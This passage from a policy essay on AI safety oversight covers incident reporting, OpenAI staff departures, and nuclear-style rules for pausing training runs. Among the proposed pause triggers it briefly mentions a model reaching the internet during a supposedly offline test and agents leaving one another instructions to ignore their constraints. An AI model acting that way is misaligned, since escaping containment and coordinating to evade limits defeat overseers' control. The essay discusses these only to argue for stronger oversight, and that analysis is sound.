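Anonymity would be much harder to provide in AI than in aviation, though. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft on similar routes, so a report without names rarely identifies the pilot. Only a few companies train frontier models, and a description of an unusual training run might reveal which one it was. To keep the company anonymous, a public summary would have to leave out details that other developers could use.

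Employees also need protection from their employers. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026 over alleged mishandling of sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026). A company is entitled to guard its secrets, and outsiders do not know what the information was. But employees who cannot tell what they are allowed to disclose may say nothing. A law could make this clearer by naming an official to whom they may always report safety concerns, including confidential technical details.

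### Robinson's resignation from OpenAI

A good reporting system may still achieve little if managers respond to every report with only a small fix. David Robinson made a similar criticism of OpenAI when he resigned in October 2026, after three and a half years there. He led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that the company had "thrived by trial and error", finding problems and then improving its safeguards. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the models became more capable.

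He blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule. He wrote that his colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that the company was sprinting "from one launch to the next" without enough care. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where slow planning and several layers of backup are meant to stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports this reply and adds that OpenAI shelved the launch of a new Astra model the same week, after it failed the company's own safety tests.

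The cancelled launch is good evidence that OpenAI acts on some bad results, even at a commercial cost. But Robinson's main example was the Hugging Face breach, which happened during testing, and a company can be strict about launches while taking too little care with its experiments. His essay is one former employee's judgement and cannot show how common the problem is. His view is still informative, because he was in charge of a dozen safety reports and did not think they had made the company careful enough. A regulator who received only the finished reports might have formed a more favourable impression of the company.

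### Who can stop a training run

For now, companies decide almost entirely for themselves whether to start or stop a training run. Fortune (2026) reported that on 28 August 2026, about six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. No American law required it to ask permission. The News International reported that by early October OpenAI was pausing training, which was also its own decision.

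Governments have some power to intervene. State attorneys general can sue. The FTC can ask a court for an order against a company, and in past settlements it has made companies delete algorithms built with improperly obtained data. The European Commission can restrict the sale of a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Most of these powers take months to use, and the Commission's apply to models on the market. The American export controls on Fable worked within days, but they had no published standard. That makes them a poor precedent for stopping a training run, where outsiders would have even less evidence for judging the decision.

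Nuclear regulation offers a better model. A reactor's operating licence sets limits on the condition of the plant and its safety equipment. If the plant falls outside a limit and the operator cannot correct the fault within a stated number of hours, the operator must usually shut the reactor down, without anyone having to prove that an accident is coming.

AI companies and regulators could agree on similar conditions before a run begins. A company might have to pause if a model reached the internet during a test that was supposed to keep it offline, if the monitoring failed, or if agents began leaving one another instructions to ignore their constraints. The company would save the latest checkpoint and the records, and could continue once someone independent had accepted its explanation. OpenAI's new rule on pausing after severe alerts already works somewhat like this, but OpenAI wrote the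 rule itself and can change it.

A pause takes time and money but does not destroy the model, because training can resume from the checkpoint. Suppose a run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each. A day's pause would cost $4.8 million, or less if the chips could do other work. A company with billions in revenue can afford that occasionally, but the engineer on duty might hesitate to spend it on a suspicion. Agreeing in advance on when to pause makes the decision easier, as long as the conditions do not cause so many false alarms that staff look for ways around them.

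They would not cover dangers that nobody had anticipated. For those, someone must have the authority to stop a run on the basis of judgement and be available when the evidence appears. An agency that worked only on weekdays could miss an entire attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays or illness. METR's six-person team at Anthropic could therefore fill one such post and do very little else.

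A practical arrangement would let the company's own security staff or an embedded evaluator pause a run immediately, and let a regulator decide whether to resume it. The regulator would need engineers who could understand the company's explanation. Without them, officials would have to accept whatever the company told them or keep the run paused for no good reason. The regulator would also need a deadline for giving a written decision, because Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had the power to act and still left 31 findings unresolved.
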